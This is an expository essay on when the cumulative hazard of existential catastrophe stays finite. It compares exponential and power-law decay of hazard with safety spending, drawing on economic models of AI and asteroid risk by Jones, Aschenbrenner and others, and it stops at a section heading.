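# When cumulative catastrophe hazard stays finite: exponential and power-law decay with safety spending

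## Hazard rates, cumulative hazard and the condition for long-run survival

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and runaway artificial intelligence. A small literature in economics treats the chance of such an event as actuaries treat death, as a rate that can rise or fall over time. Economic growth both raises and lowers this rate, because richer societies build more dangerous technologies but can also afford more protection against them.

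A civilization that faces some danger every year can still survive in the long run, but only if the yearly risks, added up over all future time, come to a finite total. Survival therefore depends largely on how quickly the risk falls, and in most of the models spending on safety makes it fall.

### From hazard to survival

The hazard rate, δ(t), is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time at time t, given that none has happened yet. Formally, it is the probability that the catastrophe occurs between t and t + dt, given that it has not occurred before t, divided by dt, in the limit as dt goes to zero (Rodríguez, *Survival Models*, 2010). Because it is a rate, it can exceed one. A constant hazard of 0.5 per year gives a 39% chance of catastrophe within a year, rather than 50%, because the hazard at each moment applies only if catastrophe has not already happened.

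Write S(t) for the probability that civilization is still there at time t, with S(0) = 1. Over a short interval dt, survival loses a fraction δ(t)dt of whatever is left:

S(t + dt) = S(t) · (1 − δ(t)dt), so dS/dt = −δ(t)S(t).

Dividing both sides by S turns the left side into the derivative of ln S. Integrating from 0 to t then gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

The integral in the exponent is the cumulative hazard up to time t. Its value over an infinite horizon is written X, and the long-run survival probability is exp(−X), which is positive when X is finite and zero when X is infinite. Two papers titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, one by Aschenbrenner (2019) and the other by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), build on this formula with different models.

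Trammell and Aschenbrenner tune their simulation so that the present-day hazard is about 0.1% a year, to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. If the hazard stayed at 0.1%, the cumulative hazard after 100 years would be 0.1, and the probability of survival would be 90%. After 1,000 years, the cumulative hazard would be 1 and the probability of survival 37%. After 10,000 years, that probability would be 0.0045%, and in the limit it would be zero. A smaller constant hazard only slows this decline. At a thousandth of the rate, it takes a thousand times as long.

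Cumulative hazard is often a better scale than probability for comparing policies. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. One way of supporting extra safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic scenario, and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. The first cut is more than twice as large in percentage points. Converting Gan's percentages to cumulative hazard gives a fall from 1.39 to 0.71 in the pessimistic scenario and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the milder one, so the policy removes a little under half of the hazard in each.

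### Why a falling hazard may not be enough

A constant hazard rules out long-run survival, so the hazard has to fall. A hazard that falls from 0.1% to 0.01% and stays there also rules it out, because it is constant from then on. Even a hazard that approaches zero can have an infinite total if it falls too slowly.

If the hazard starts at δ₀ and falls at a constant proportional rate r, then δ(t) = δ₀·exp(−rt), and its integral over all future time is δ₀/r, which is finite. With δ₀ at 0.1% a year and r at 1% a year, X is 0.1 and the long-run survival probability is about 90%. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) expresses such totals in "years at risk", the number of years at the initial hazard that would give the same cumulative hazard as the entire future. In this example, that number is 1/r, or 100 years.

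Now let the hazard fall as a power of time. For a power law it matters where the clock starts, so suppose that it reads t₀ = 100 years today, that today's hazard δ₀ is again 0.1%, and that δ(t) = δ₀·(t/t₀)^(−κ) from here on. The cumulative hazard between today and a later clock time T is

δ₀t₀/(κ − 1) · [1 − (T/t₀)^(1−κ)] when κ is not 1, and δ₀t₀ · ln(T/t₀) when κ = 1.

If κ is above 1, the term (T/t₀)^(1−κ) goes to zero as T grows, and the cumulative hazard approaches δ₀t₀/(κ − 1). If κ is below 1, the term and the cumulative hazard both grow without limit. Survival then follows what the blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes as a "stretched exponential", which falls more slowly than survival under a constant hazard but still approaches zero. At κ = 1, the cumulative hazard grows logarithmically, which is very slow but still without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner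 use the same condition for a hazard proportional to t^(−κ), whose cumulative total is finite if and only if κ is above 1.

Dividing the future into periods that double in length (years 100 to 200, 200 to 400, 400 to 800 and so on) shows why the boundary is at κ = 1. Under a 1/t hazard, each period is twice as long as the one before but has half the hazard per year, so each adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard, about 0.07 in this example, and the total grows without limit. With κ = 2, each period adds half as much as the one before, so the total stays finite. With κ = 1/2, each adds about 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the total again grows without limit.

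A hazard proportional to 1/(t·(ln t)^p), with p > 0, falls faster than 1/t but more slowly than any steeper power of t. Substituting u = ln t, so that du = dt/t, turns its integral into the integral of u^(−p), which is the same as in the power-law case. The cumulative hazard is therefore finite if p is above 1 and infinite otherwise. At p = 1 it grows as ln(ln t).

The table puts all of these hazards at 0.1% a year when the clock reads 100. The figures come from evaluating the integrals above.

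| How the hazard falls | Survival to year 10,000 | Survival to year 1,000,000 | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005% | effectively 0 | 0 |
| t^(−1/2) | 17% | 2.5 in a billion | 0 |
| 1/t | 63% | 40% | 0 |
| 1/(t·ln t) | 73% | 60% | 0 |
| 1/(t·(ln t)²) | 79% | 74% | 63% |
| t^(−1.01) | 64% | 41% | 0.0045% |
| t^(−1.1) | 69% | 55% | 37% |
| t^(−2) | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Exponential, 1% a year | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

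The last column does not track the others very well. A civilization under the 1/(t·ln t) hazard is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually, yet it is more likely to survive the first million years than one under the t^(−1.1) hazard, which has a 37% chance of never suffering one. Under the 1/(t·ln t) hazard, the probability of survival takes roughly 10^297 years to fall to 10%.

For X to be finite, the hazard must eventually fall faster than 1/t by a sufficient margin. Dividing 1/t by any fixed positive power of t is enough, even t^0.01. Dividing it by ln t is not enough, but dividing it by (ln t)² is. More generally, X is finite if the hazard from some date on stays below a curve with a finite area under it, and infinite if the hazard stays above a curve with an infinite area under it. The hazard before that date doesn't affect whether X is finite, because a finite hazard over a finite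 period adds a finite amount.

There is no slowest rate at which hazard can fall and still leave a chance of surviving forever. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows this for an entity that protects itself by making ever more copies. Any copying schedule that leaves some chance of lasting forever can be slowed by repeating one period's number of copies before moving on. The delay multiplies the chance of survival by a factor below one but above zero, so the slower schedule also leaves some chance, and it can be delayed again in the same way.

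Strictly, the hazard does not have to settle towards zero. Suppose it repeatedly rises to 1% a year, first for one year and then for half as long each time. Together, these spikes add only 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. This is the sort of exception covered by the "roughly" in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim that avoiding certain catastrophe requires a world on track to grow ever safer. The exception does not affect smooth hazards like those in the table.

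### Counting year by year

The same condition holds when risk is counted year by year. Eubanks writes pₙ for the probability of surviving year n, given survival up to then, so the chance of surviving forever is the infinite product p₁·p₂·p₃·…. If pₙ is constant and below one, the product is zero. His example of a slow but sufficient improvement is pₙ = exp(−c·n^(−1−ε)), where c sets the first year's risk and ε (in this example only) is the small positive amount by which the decay exponent exceeds the boundary value of 1. Multiplying the terms adds the exponents, so the product is exp(−c·Σn^(−1−ε)). The sum is finite for any positive ε, so the product is above zero.

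With ε = 1, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the cumulative hazard over the infinite future equals about 1.64 years at the first year's rate. As ε shrinks, the total grows and is always at least 1/ε years at that rate. At ε = 0.01, it is at least 100 years, but it is still finite, so the probability of surviving indefinitely remains above zero.

One-off gambles also add to the cumulative hazard, X. The survivorship post treats a single risky transition as a spike of hazard that multiplies survival by some factor at one moment. A gamble with a 10% chance of disaster multiplies survival by 0.9 and adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to X. If X was finite before, it stays finite after any finite number of such gambles, provided none is certain to end in disaster. With an infinite series of gambles, X stays finite only if the sum of their chances of disaster is finite.

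### One persistent danger is enough

If civilization faces two sources of catastrophe with hazards δ₁ and δ₂, the chance that either strikes in a short interval dt is (δ₁ + δ₂)dt, because the chance of both striking is negligible. The hazards therefore add, as do the cumulative hazards X₁ and X₂, and the probability of long-run survival is exp(−(X₁ + X₂)). The sources do not have to be independent, as long as each hazard is conditional on neither catastrophe having happened yet.

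If the cumulative hazard from any one danger is infinite, the combined total is infinite too. Suppose one danger follows the t^(−2) path in the table, with a total of 0.1, and a second stays at one in a million a year because nobody has found a way to reduce it. The second adds only 0.1 over the first hundred thousand years. After a million years, though, the combined total is about 1.1 and the chance of survival is 33%, and after ten million years that chance is 0.004%. Eliminating the first danger would improve the odds over any given period, but it would not make long-run survival possible.

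In Eubanks's backup example, data copied onto one more independent drive each year has a positive chance of lasting forever. But if a giant comet has a constant yearly probability q of destroying every copy at once, the chance of surviving n years is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which goes to zero. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that any shared risk that never diminishes towards zero rules out long-run survival, and they expect such risks to dominate in reality. By the convergence test, a shared risk that diminished towards zero only as fast as 1/t would also rule it out.

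### Finite does not mean small

When Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that survival is possible, they mean that X is finite, so the probability of survival, exp(−X), is above zero. This is a weak property, since X = 10 is finite but leaves only a 0.0045% chance of survival, or about one in 22,000. The t^(−1.01) hazard rate in the table also has a finite total but leaves very little chance of survival.

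Reducing the cumulative hazard X from infinity to a finite value can therefore matter less than reducing an X that is already finite. Lowering X from infinity to 10 raises the probability of long-run survival from zero to 0.0045%, while lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises that probability from 37% to 90%. The convergence test determines only whether long-run survival is possible. How likely it is depends on the size of X, which depends on the starting hazard and what happens early, as well as on the tail.

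### What "surviving forever" means

Nobody in this literature expects humanity to survive forever. Aschenbrenner notes that surviving to "infinity" in his model means that civilization does not destroy itself, and he leaves out other natural and physical limits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise count only human-caused catastrophes, and remark that a civilization that avoids all of those will succumb to a natural one instead.

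Some such convention is needed because hazards add. Natural extinction risk is small (the estimate both papers cite is below one in 870,000 per year), but if it stayed constant, it would make the total cumulative hazard infinite, and every model would give a long-run survival probability of zero. With natural risk left out, exp(−X) is the probability that no self-inflicted catastrophe ever happens in a world without natural extinction. Including natural risk slightly raises the chance of escaping self-destruction, because a natural extinction may come first. At a constant self-inflicted hazard of 0.1% a year and a natural one of one in 870,000, this happens about once in 871 times.

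### Safety spending and the two decay laws

In the economic models, the hazard depends on safety spending and a danger factor. Safety spending, H, is the amount of resources devoted to lowering the hazard, rather than a share of output, so an economy that always spends 1% of its income on safety has rising H as long as it grows. The danger factor, D(t), is what the hazard would be at time t if safety spending had stayed at its starting level. It grows with consumption or technology.

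Under exponential decay the hazard is

δ = D·exp(−aH),

where a is a constant and H counts spending above the starting level. Each extra unit of spending removes the same fraction of the hazard. Under power-law decay it is

δ = D·H^(−β),

where H counts multiples of the starting level. Here each doubling of spending removes the same fraction. The safety exponent β is the percentage fall in the hazard when safety spending rises by one percent. Under exponential decay the corresponding percentage is aH, which itself rises as spending rises, so the two laws part company at high levels of spending. If one unit of spending halves the hazard under the exponential law, ten units cut it to about a thousandth. Under a power law with β = 1, the same cut takes a thousand times the starting budget.

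Aschenbrenner uses a power law, in which the hazard is a constant times C^ε·H^(−β). Here C is total consumption, H is safety spending, and the danger exponent ε is the percentage rise in the hazard when consumption rises by one percent. The danger factor is the constant times C^ε. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, uses an exponential law with accumulated safety knowledge in place of spending. In that model, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36.

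Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also uses an exponential curve, for a one-time risk from AI, but in his model spending can reduce only part of the risk, leaving a residual floor. This floor adds only a bounded amount of risk because the risk occurs once. If a hazard recurs every year, a constant floor makes X infinite, even if spending eliminates the rest of the hazard.

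The cumulative hazard X is the integral of D(t)·exp(−aH(t)) under exponential decay, or of D(t)·H(t)^(−β) under power-law decay, so whether it is finite depends on how fast H grows relative to D. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule, multiplying the danger by (1 + t)^(−2), while the danger grows as (1 + t)^k. The hazard is then (1 + t)^(k−2). For k below 1, its total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 at k = 0.5 and 10 at k = 0.9. For k of 1 or more, the total is infinite, even though the protection schedule is the same.

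## Exponential decay: Jones's curve for spending on AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend to make advanced AI less likely to kill everyone. Jones relates spending to risk with the curve

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·exp(−αNx).

Here δ is the probability of a single catastrophe at the end of a period, not a rate. Each of N people spends x on safety, so total spending is Nx. With no spending, the two terms add up to δ₀. Spending shrinks only the second term, so even an unlimited budget leaves a residual floor of (1 − φ)δ₀. The fraction of the risk that spending can remove is φ, and α sets how quickly this removable risk falls as spending rises.

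In the baseline, the period lasts ten years. With δ₀ at 1% and φ at 0.5, the floor is 0.5%. Jones considers 1% relatively conservative. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Nobody has measured α, so Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety. His baseline answer is half. Each further year's GDP would halve what remained, which is exponential decay. The first year's GDP lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second lowers it to 0.625%. With spending expressed as a share of GDP over the whole decade, αN is 10·ln 2, or about 6.93.

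### The baseline optimum

People in the model give up some consumption for ten years to improve their chances of living out the rest of their lives. Jones values a life at $10 million, the figure US agencies commonly use. This equals about 180 years of average consumption, or about 120 years after accounting for discounting and the ten years of life that pass before the risk arrives. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

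Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Over a decade that comes to 1.58 years' GDP, which multiplies the removable risk by 0.5^1.58, or about one third. The removable risk falls from 0.5% to 0.17%. Adding the 0.5% floor leaves a total risk of 0.67%, about one third lower than the 1% without spending.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk | Floor |
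|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0.5% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 1.0% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0.8% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% | 0.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 0.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 0.5% |

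In the last row, the value of survival triples and optimal spending nearly doubles, but the risk falls by only another 0.11 percentage points because it was already close to the floor.

The slides Jones presented in August 2025 keep the same function and baseline values. He also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The original paper and Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, both report that optimal spending in these simulations averages slightly above 8% of GDP and is zero in about a third of cases.

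The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, but it cuts the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years' income if a life is worth 120 years' income. Jones's condition for the optimum appears to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year in the cost. Including all ten years in the cost would make the baseline optimum zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety. This changes how much it is worth spending, but not how much a given amount of spending lowers the risk, and only the latter matters for whether the cumulative hazard is finite.

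### If the same risk came back every decade

Lashkari (2025), in a *Discussion* of Jones's paper, calls its framework static and sketches an alternative to the one-time risk. In this alternative, society chooses its safety spending every period and faces a new chance of catastrophe each time. Neither economist works out what this would mean for long-run survival, but Jones's curve is easy to extend. Suppose the same risk, with the same parameters, returns every decade.

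Even with an unlimited budget, each decade then carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The probability of surviving n decades is at most 0.995ⁿ, which halves about every 1,400 years and falls to 0.7% after 10,000 years, so the long-run survival probability is zero however much society spends. Survival probability halves about every 1,040 years at Jones's optimum of 15.8% of GDP and about every 690 years with no spending, which is half the time it takes with an unlimited budget.

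A higher φ makes the probability of survival fall more slowly. If spending could remove 99% of the risk (φ = 0.99), the risk would never drop below 0.01% a decade, and at that level the probability of survival would halve about every 69,000 years. Only φ = 1 leaves any chance of surviving indefinitely. Jones's simulations draw φ uniformly between 0 and 1, so the chance of drawing exactly 1 is zero.

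The floor also changes how the risk responds to spending. Without a floor, each 1% increase in spending lowers the hazard by a larger percentage than the last. When half of the risk cannot be removed, the reduction from a 1% increase peaks at about 0.28% and then falls towards zero, because the floor makes up more and more of the remaining hazard. At Jones's optimum the reduction is 0.275%, already close to the peak.

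Some dangers may have a much lower floor than AI. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) compares AI with asteroids. The probability of an impact that might bring down civilization is about one in 700,000 a year, and the ability to deflect an asteroid spotted years ahead may eventually become almost perfect. Her rough guess is that NASA's planetary defence programme has already halved the risk permanently, provided some spending on surveillance continues. A hazard that stayed at half of one in 700,000 would still halve the probability of survival about every 970,000 years, so even for asteroids, indefinite survival would require deflection to keep improving.

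A floor could fall over time if new methods reduced a danger that no amount of money can reduce today, which would raise φ. Long-run survival would then require the cumulative hazards of both the floor and the removable part to be finite. In Jones's formula φ is a constant, so extra spending cannot make the floor's cumulative hazard finite.

### Four spending paths without a floor

With φ = 1, Jones's curve becomes the exponential law D·exp(−aH), where H is annual spending in units of today's annual GDP. Spending a tenth of GDP every year for a decade adds up to one year's GDP. If Jones's baseline effectiveness carries over to a recurring risk, each tenth of today's GDP in the annual budget therefore halves the hazard, so a is about 6.93.

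Since D·exp(−aH) equals exp(ln D − aH) and 1/t equals exp(−ln t), the hazard falls faster than 1/t only if aH outgrows ln D + ln t. X is finite if aH exceeds that sum by any fixed positive multiple of ln t. Under exponential decay, the danger factor D enters this condition only through its logarithm, so fairly slow growth in spending can keep up with fast growth in danger.

| Safety spending H | Danger factor D | Hazard | Cumulative hazard X |
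|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, H₀ | Constant | D·exp(−aH₀) | Infinite |
| h·ln(1 + t) | Constant | D·(1 + t)^(−ah) | D/(ah − 1) if ah > 1, otherwise infinite |
| ht | D₀·exp(dt) | D₀·exp(−(ah − d)t) | D₀/(ah − d) if ah > d, otherwise infinite |
| h·(exp(gt) − 1) | D₀·exp(dt) | D₀·exp(dt − ah·(exp(gt) − 1)) | Finite for any positive h and g |

If safety spending is constant, it multiplies the danger by a fixed factor, so a constant danger leaves a constant hazard. The probability of survival then tends to zero over time, however large the budget, and falls faster if the danger grows.

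This assumes that each decade's spending protects only that decade. If protection accumulates instead, total protection grows linearly under a constant budget. With spending at 15.8% of GDP and no floor, a 1% risk per decade falls to 0.33% and stays there if protection must be bought again each decade. If protection accumulates, the risk is 0.33% in the first decade, 0.11% in the second and 0.04% in the third, and the total over all future decades is only about 0.5%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that accumulates in this way, with each addition of ln 2 halving the hazard.

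If spending grows logarithmically, as H = h·ln(1 + t), and the danger stays constant, the hazard falls as (1 + t)^(−ah), so its total is finite only if ah exceeds 1. With a = 6.93, h must exceed 14.4% of today's GDP. At exactly that value, each doubling of 1 + t raises the budget by a tenth of today's GDP and halves the hazard, which is the 1/t case.

Suppose that t is measured in decades and D is 1% a decade. If h is 20% of today's GDP, then ah is 1.39, X is 0.026 and the long-run survival probability is 97%. The budget grows slowly, reaching 48% of today's GDP after a century, 1.4 times today's GDP after 10,000 years and 2.3 times after a million. If h is 10% instead, the budget is always half as large, ah is 0.69 and the long-run survival probability is zero, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is still 79%, and the chance of surviving a million years is 34%.

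Logarithmic spending can keep cumulative hazard finite against a constant danger only because the decay is exponential; under power-law decay it would fail whatever the exponent. If the danger D grows as (1 + t)^k, the threshold for h rises from 1 to 1 + k, and if D grows exponentially, no value of h is high enough.

Safety spending that grows linearly can offset an exponentially growing danger. If H = ht and D grows at rate d, the hazard changes at rate d − ah. It falls exponentially if ah > d, stays constant if ah = d and grows if ah < d.

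A danger that grows at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. To cancel each doubling, society must add a tenth of today's GDP to the annual budget over those 35 years, or about 0.29% of today's GDP each year. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, the long-run probability of survival is 93% with annual additions of 0.5% of today's GDP and 28% with additions of 0.3%. With additions of 0.25%, the hazard grows and the probability is zero. Near the threshold, small differences in spending growth or in the effectiveness parameter *a* greatly change the probability of survival, and Jones's simulations allow for a very wide range of effectiveness.

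**Exponential spending.** If a society spends a constant share of a steadily growing economy on safety, its safety spending grows exponentially. The term a·h·exp(gt) eventually outgrows dt, however small h and g are and however large d is, so the cumulative hazard is finite even if the danger grows exponentially. It could be infinite only if the logarithm of the danger also grew roughly exponentially, at least as fast as spending.

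Safety spending can eventually bring the hazard down, but too late to make survival likely. For example, a society might already spend 1% of GDP on safety, keep to that share while the economy grows at 2% a year, and face a hazard of 0.1% a year today. Evaluating the integral gives a long-run survival probability of 77% if the danger grows at 1% a year, 49% at 2%, and 8% at 3%. At 5%, the hazard rises for about 180 years, to a peak of roughly 0.7 a year, before spending brings it down. The cumulative hazard X is then finite, at about 56, but the chance of survival is less than one in a trillion trillion.

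Economic growth also does not guarantee that safety spending will grow. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence between 2015 and 2024. Under rough assumptions, including a generous total cost of $3 billion, she finds that this spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. Most Americans favour asteroid defence, so lack of public support does not seem to explain the gap. She suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may prefer to leave the expense to others.

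### Amounts of spending and shares of output

In all four paths, H is an amount. If the hazard depends instead on the share of output that goes to safety, the exponential path no longer works, because economic growth does not raise a constant share. Even a rising share cannot exceed one.

Jones's formula uses the amount spent, Nx. But he sets both N and initial output to one and gives society a single period in which to spend, so in his calculations the amount equals the share of GDP spent. His measure of effectiveness, the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP eliminates, could therefore mean two things in a growing economy. If the fraction is one half at first, then once output has doubled, spending a year's GDP might eliminate three quarters of the removable risk, because it buys twice as much protection. Or it might still eliminate half, because only the share matters.

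Long-run survival differs greatly depending on whether the amount spent on safety or the share of output spent reduces the hazard. Suppose society spends 15.8% of its output every year, output grows at 2% a year, and the hazard without any spending would be a constant 0.1% a year with no floor. If the amount matters, the hazard falls faster and faster, the cumulative hazard X is just under 0.01, and the long-run survival probability is about 99%. If the share matters, the hazard stays at a third of its original value, the survival probability halves about every 2,100 years, and its long-run value is zero.

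Devoting all output to safety would not change that. Spending ten years' GDP each decade would halve the hazard ten times, to 1/1,024 of its original value, and the probability of survival would halve about every 710,000 years. The limit on the share of output spent on safety puts a floor under the hazard even though φ is 1. If the danger also grew, the hazard would rise again once the share reached its limit.

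Which version is more realistic, the amount spent or the share of GDP, depends on what the money buys. Discovering a vaccine design or a proof that a system is safe costs the same however large the economy it protects, which favours the amount. Inspecting laboratories seems to fit the share better, because an economy with twice as many laboratories needs twice as many inspectors to give each the same attention. If safety work consists mainly of human labour, and pay rises in line with output per worker, a constant share of GDP employs a constant share of the workforce. Rising spending then cuts the hazard further only if the population grows or each hour of work achieves more.

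In intermediate cases, protection depends on H/Y^m, where Y is output and m lies between 0 (the pure amount) and 1 (the pure share). Spending a constant share of output then makes protection grow in proportion to Y^(1−m). If output grows exponentially, so does protection for any m below 1, and it eventually overcomes any exponentially growing danger. But if m = 0.9 and output grows at 2% a year, protection grows at only 0.2% a year, so the hazard can remain high for a very long time first.

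Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what fraction of consumption a society would give up every year, forever, to avoid existential risk from AI. They find that it would be at least 10% even if the risk were as low as the most optimistic experts believe. They assume the payment buys complete safety, so this share measures only what safety is worth. If spending instead lowers a recurring hazard gradually, spending 10% of consumption every year, forever, could lead to either near-certain survival or certain catastrophe, depending on whether the hazard responds to the amount spent or its share of consumption.

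## Power-law decay: safety spending against growing danger

Under exponential decay, if safety spending and danger both grow exponentially, spending always ends up reducing the hazard faster than danger raises it, although this may happen too late. Under power-law decay it may never happen, because each halving of the hazard requires multiplying the budget by the same factor and so costs more than the one before.

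With C and H counted as multiples of today's consumption and today's safety spending, Aschenbrenner's power law is

δ = δ₀·C^ε·H^(−β),

where δ₀ is today's hazard. In his simulation the danger exponent ε is 0.4 and the safety exponent β is 0.3. Each doubling of consumption then raises the hazard by 32%, and each doubling of safety spending lowers it by 19%. Cancelling one doubling of consumption takes 2.5 times the safety budget. Halving the hazard while consumption stands still takes ten times the budget.

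Aschenbrenner chose these exponents for illustration and says he lacks good information about many of his parameters. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a blog post on extending his model, explains why better estimates may never arrive. Estimating the parameters in the obvious way would require historical data on consumption, safety spending and the chance of a man-made existential catastrophe. The post rates the spending data as very hard to get and the catastrophe data as close to impossible.

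### The growth-rate condition

Suppose that consumption grows at a constant rate g_C and safety spending at a constant rate g_H, so that C = exp(g_C·t) and H = exp(g_H·t). The hazard is then

δ(t) = δ₀·exp(εg_C·t)·exp(−βg_H·t) = δ₀·exp(−(βg_H − εg_C)·t).

Growth in consumption pushes the hazard up at the rate εg_C, and growth in spending pushes it down at the rate βg_H. If βg_H is larger, the hazard falls exponentially and its integral over all future time is

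X = δ₀/(βg_H − εg_C).

If βg_H equals εg_C, the hazard stays at δ₀ forever, and if εg_C is larger, the hazard grows. X is infinite in both cases. X is therefore finite exactly when βg_H exceeds εg_C, that is, when safety spending grows more than ε/β times as fast as consumption.

With Aschenbrenner's exponents, ε/β is 4/3, so if consumption grows at 1.5% a year, safety spending has to grow at more than 2%. The table starts from a hazard of 0.1% a year, the level he uses for the present day.

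| Growth of safety spending | Change in the hazard, per year | Cumulative hazard X | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | +0.15% | Infinite | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| 2.1% | −0.03% | 3.33 | 4% |
| 2.5% | −0.15% | 0.67 | 51% |
| 3% | −0.3% | 0.33 | 72% |
| 4% | −0.6% | 0.17 | 85% |

Most of the gain comes well above the threshold. Going from 2% to 2.1% makes indefinite survival possible but still unlikely, because the hazard takes about 2,300 years to halve. The chance of surviving the first thousand years rises only from 37% to 42%.

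The condition doesn't depend on the starting hazard or the starting budget. A society that spent ten times as much from the start, with the same growth afterwards, would halve its hazard at every date. At 3% growth, that would raise the long-run probability of survival from 72% to 85%. At 2% growth, the probability would take twice as long to decay but would still fall to zero.

The first row of the table describes a society that keeps safety spending in a fixed proportion to consumption. Aschenbrenner calls this fixed division of workers and scientists a "rule of thumb" allocation, and finds that the hazard eventually changes at ε − β times the whole economy's growth rate. Here ε is larger than β, so the hazard rises, doubling about every 460 years. If the exponents were swapped, with ε at 0.3 and β at 0.4, the same fixed proportion would give a 51% chance of long-run survival.

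When ε is greater than β, safety spending must therefore grow faster than consumption forever. An economy can do this only by letting consumption grow more slowly than it otherwise could.

The gap between spending and consumption must be even wider if economic growth dilutes protection. Suppose protection depends on safety spending divided by the square root of output, which is halfway between the amount spent and its share of output. If output grows at 1.5%, 3% growth in spending counts as only 2.25%, and the long-run survival probability falls from 72% to 26%. Such partial dilution only delays safety under exponential decay, whereas under a power law it can make X infinite because it is subtracted directly from the growth rate of spending.

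### Delays, accelerations and changing exponents

The condition depends on long-run growth, so a temporary lapse in safety spending does not affect it. Suppose that safety spending stays flat for 50 years while consumption grows at 1.5% a year, and that spending then grows at 3% a year forever. During the lapse, the hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.135% a year. It then falls by 0.3% a year, the same rate as without the lapse, but starts later and from a higher level. X rises from 0.33 to 0.51, and long-run survival drops from 72% to 60%. A lapse of 200 years would lower survival to 22%.

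The post on extending Aschenbrenner's model suggests also letting the safety exponent β rise over time if, for example, wisdom grows for reasons other than economic growth. Whether cumulative hazard stays finite then depends on the level at which β settles. With consumption growing at 1.5% and spending at 2%, that level has to be above 0.3.

Speeding up the growth of consumption and safety spending together reduces the cumulative hazard X, provided X is finite to begin with. If their growth rates double from 1.5% and 3% to 3% and 6%, the annual hazard falls twice as fast, X halves, and the probability of survival rises from 72% to 85%. If both rates halve, survival falls to 51%. If growth stops altogether, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year and survival tends to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out more generally that moving faster through the same series of risky states leaves less time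 for a catastrophe in each.

Long-run survival is possible only if safety spending grows fast enough relative to consumption. If safety spending growth stays at 3% while consumption growth rises from 1.5% to 2.25%, βg_H and εg_C become equal and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero.

### Polynomial growth

Growth need not be exponential. Suppose that the danger factor grows as (1 + t/τ)^k and safety spending as (1 + t/τ)^m, where τ is a number of years that sets the pace. The hazard is then δ₀·(1 + t/τ)^(k−βm). A hazard that falls as a power of time has a finite total only if the power is steeper than 1, so the condition is

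βm > k + 1,

and the total is X = δ₀τ/(βm − k − 1).

The condition for exponential growth has no extra 1, because whenever protection grows at a faster exponential rate than danger, the hazard falls exponentially and the cumulative hazard stays finite. With polynomial growth, protection can outpace danger forever while the hazard still falls no faster than 1/t, which makes the cumulative hazard infinite.

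With β at 0.3, spending has to grow faster than t^3.3 to keep cumulative hazard finite if the danger is constant, faster than t^6.7 if the danger grows in proportion to time, and faster than t^10 if it grows as the square of time. For a constant danger, a starting hazard of 0.1% a year and a τ of 100 years, the long-run survival probability is 82% with m = 5 and 61% with m = 4. With m = 3 it is zero, even though spending grows 1,331-fold in the first thousand years.

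These thresholds assume that each year's spending protects only that year. If protection depends on all spending to date, the total grows as t^(m+1) and the condition relaxes to β(m + 1) > k + 1. A constant budget could then keep the cumulative hazard from a constant danger finite, but only if β is above 1. Under exponential decay, the same budget does so however weak the effect of spending is. When budgets grow exponentially, accumulation does not change the power-law threshold, because total spending eventually grows at the same rate as annual spending.

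Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, with hazard (1 + t)^(k−2), fits this scheme, where βm is fixed at 2. The long-run survival probability is 37% if the danger is constant (k = 0), 14% if it grows as the square root of time (k = 0.5), and zero if it grows in proportion to time (k = 1).

The figures are low because the example uses units in which the hazard starts at one per unit of time. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1% a year and τ is 100 years, the same three values of k give survival probabilities of 90%, 82% and zero. The scale of the hazard changes the odds where survival is possible, but not the boundary at k = 1.

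In the main model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, and the hazard eventually falls as a power of the technology level. That power is −0.2 with the simulation's parameters, so polynomial technology growth would have to be faster than t^5 for civilization to have any chance of long-run survival.

### The two laws side by side

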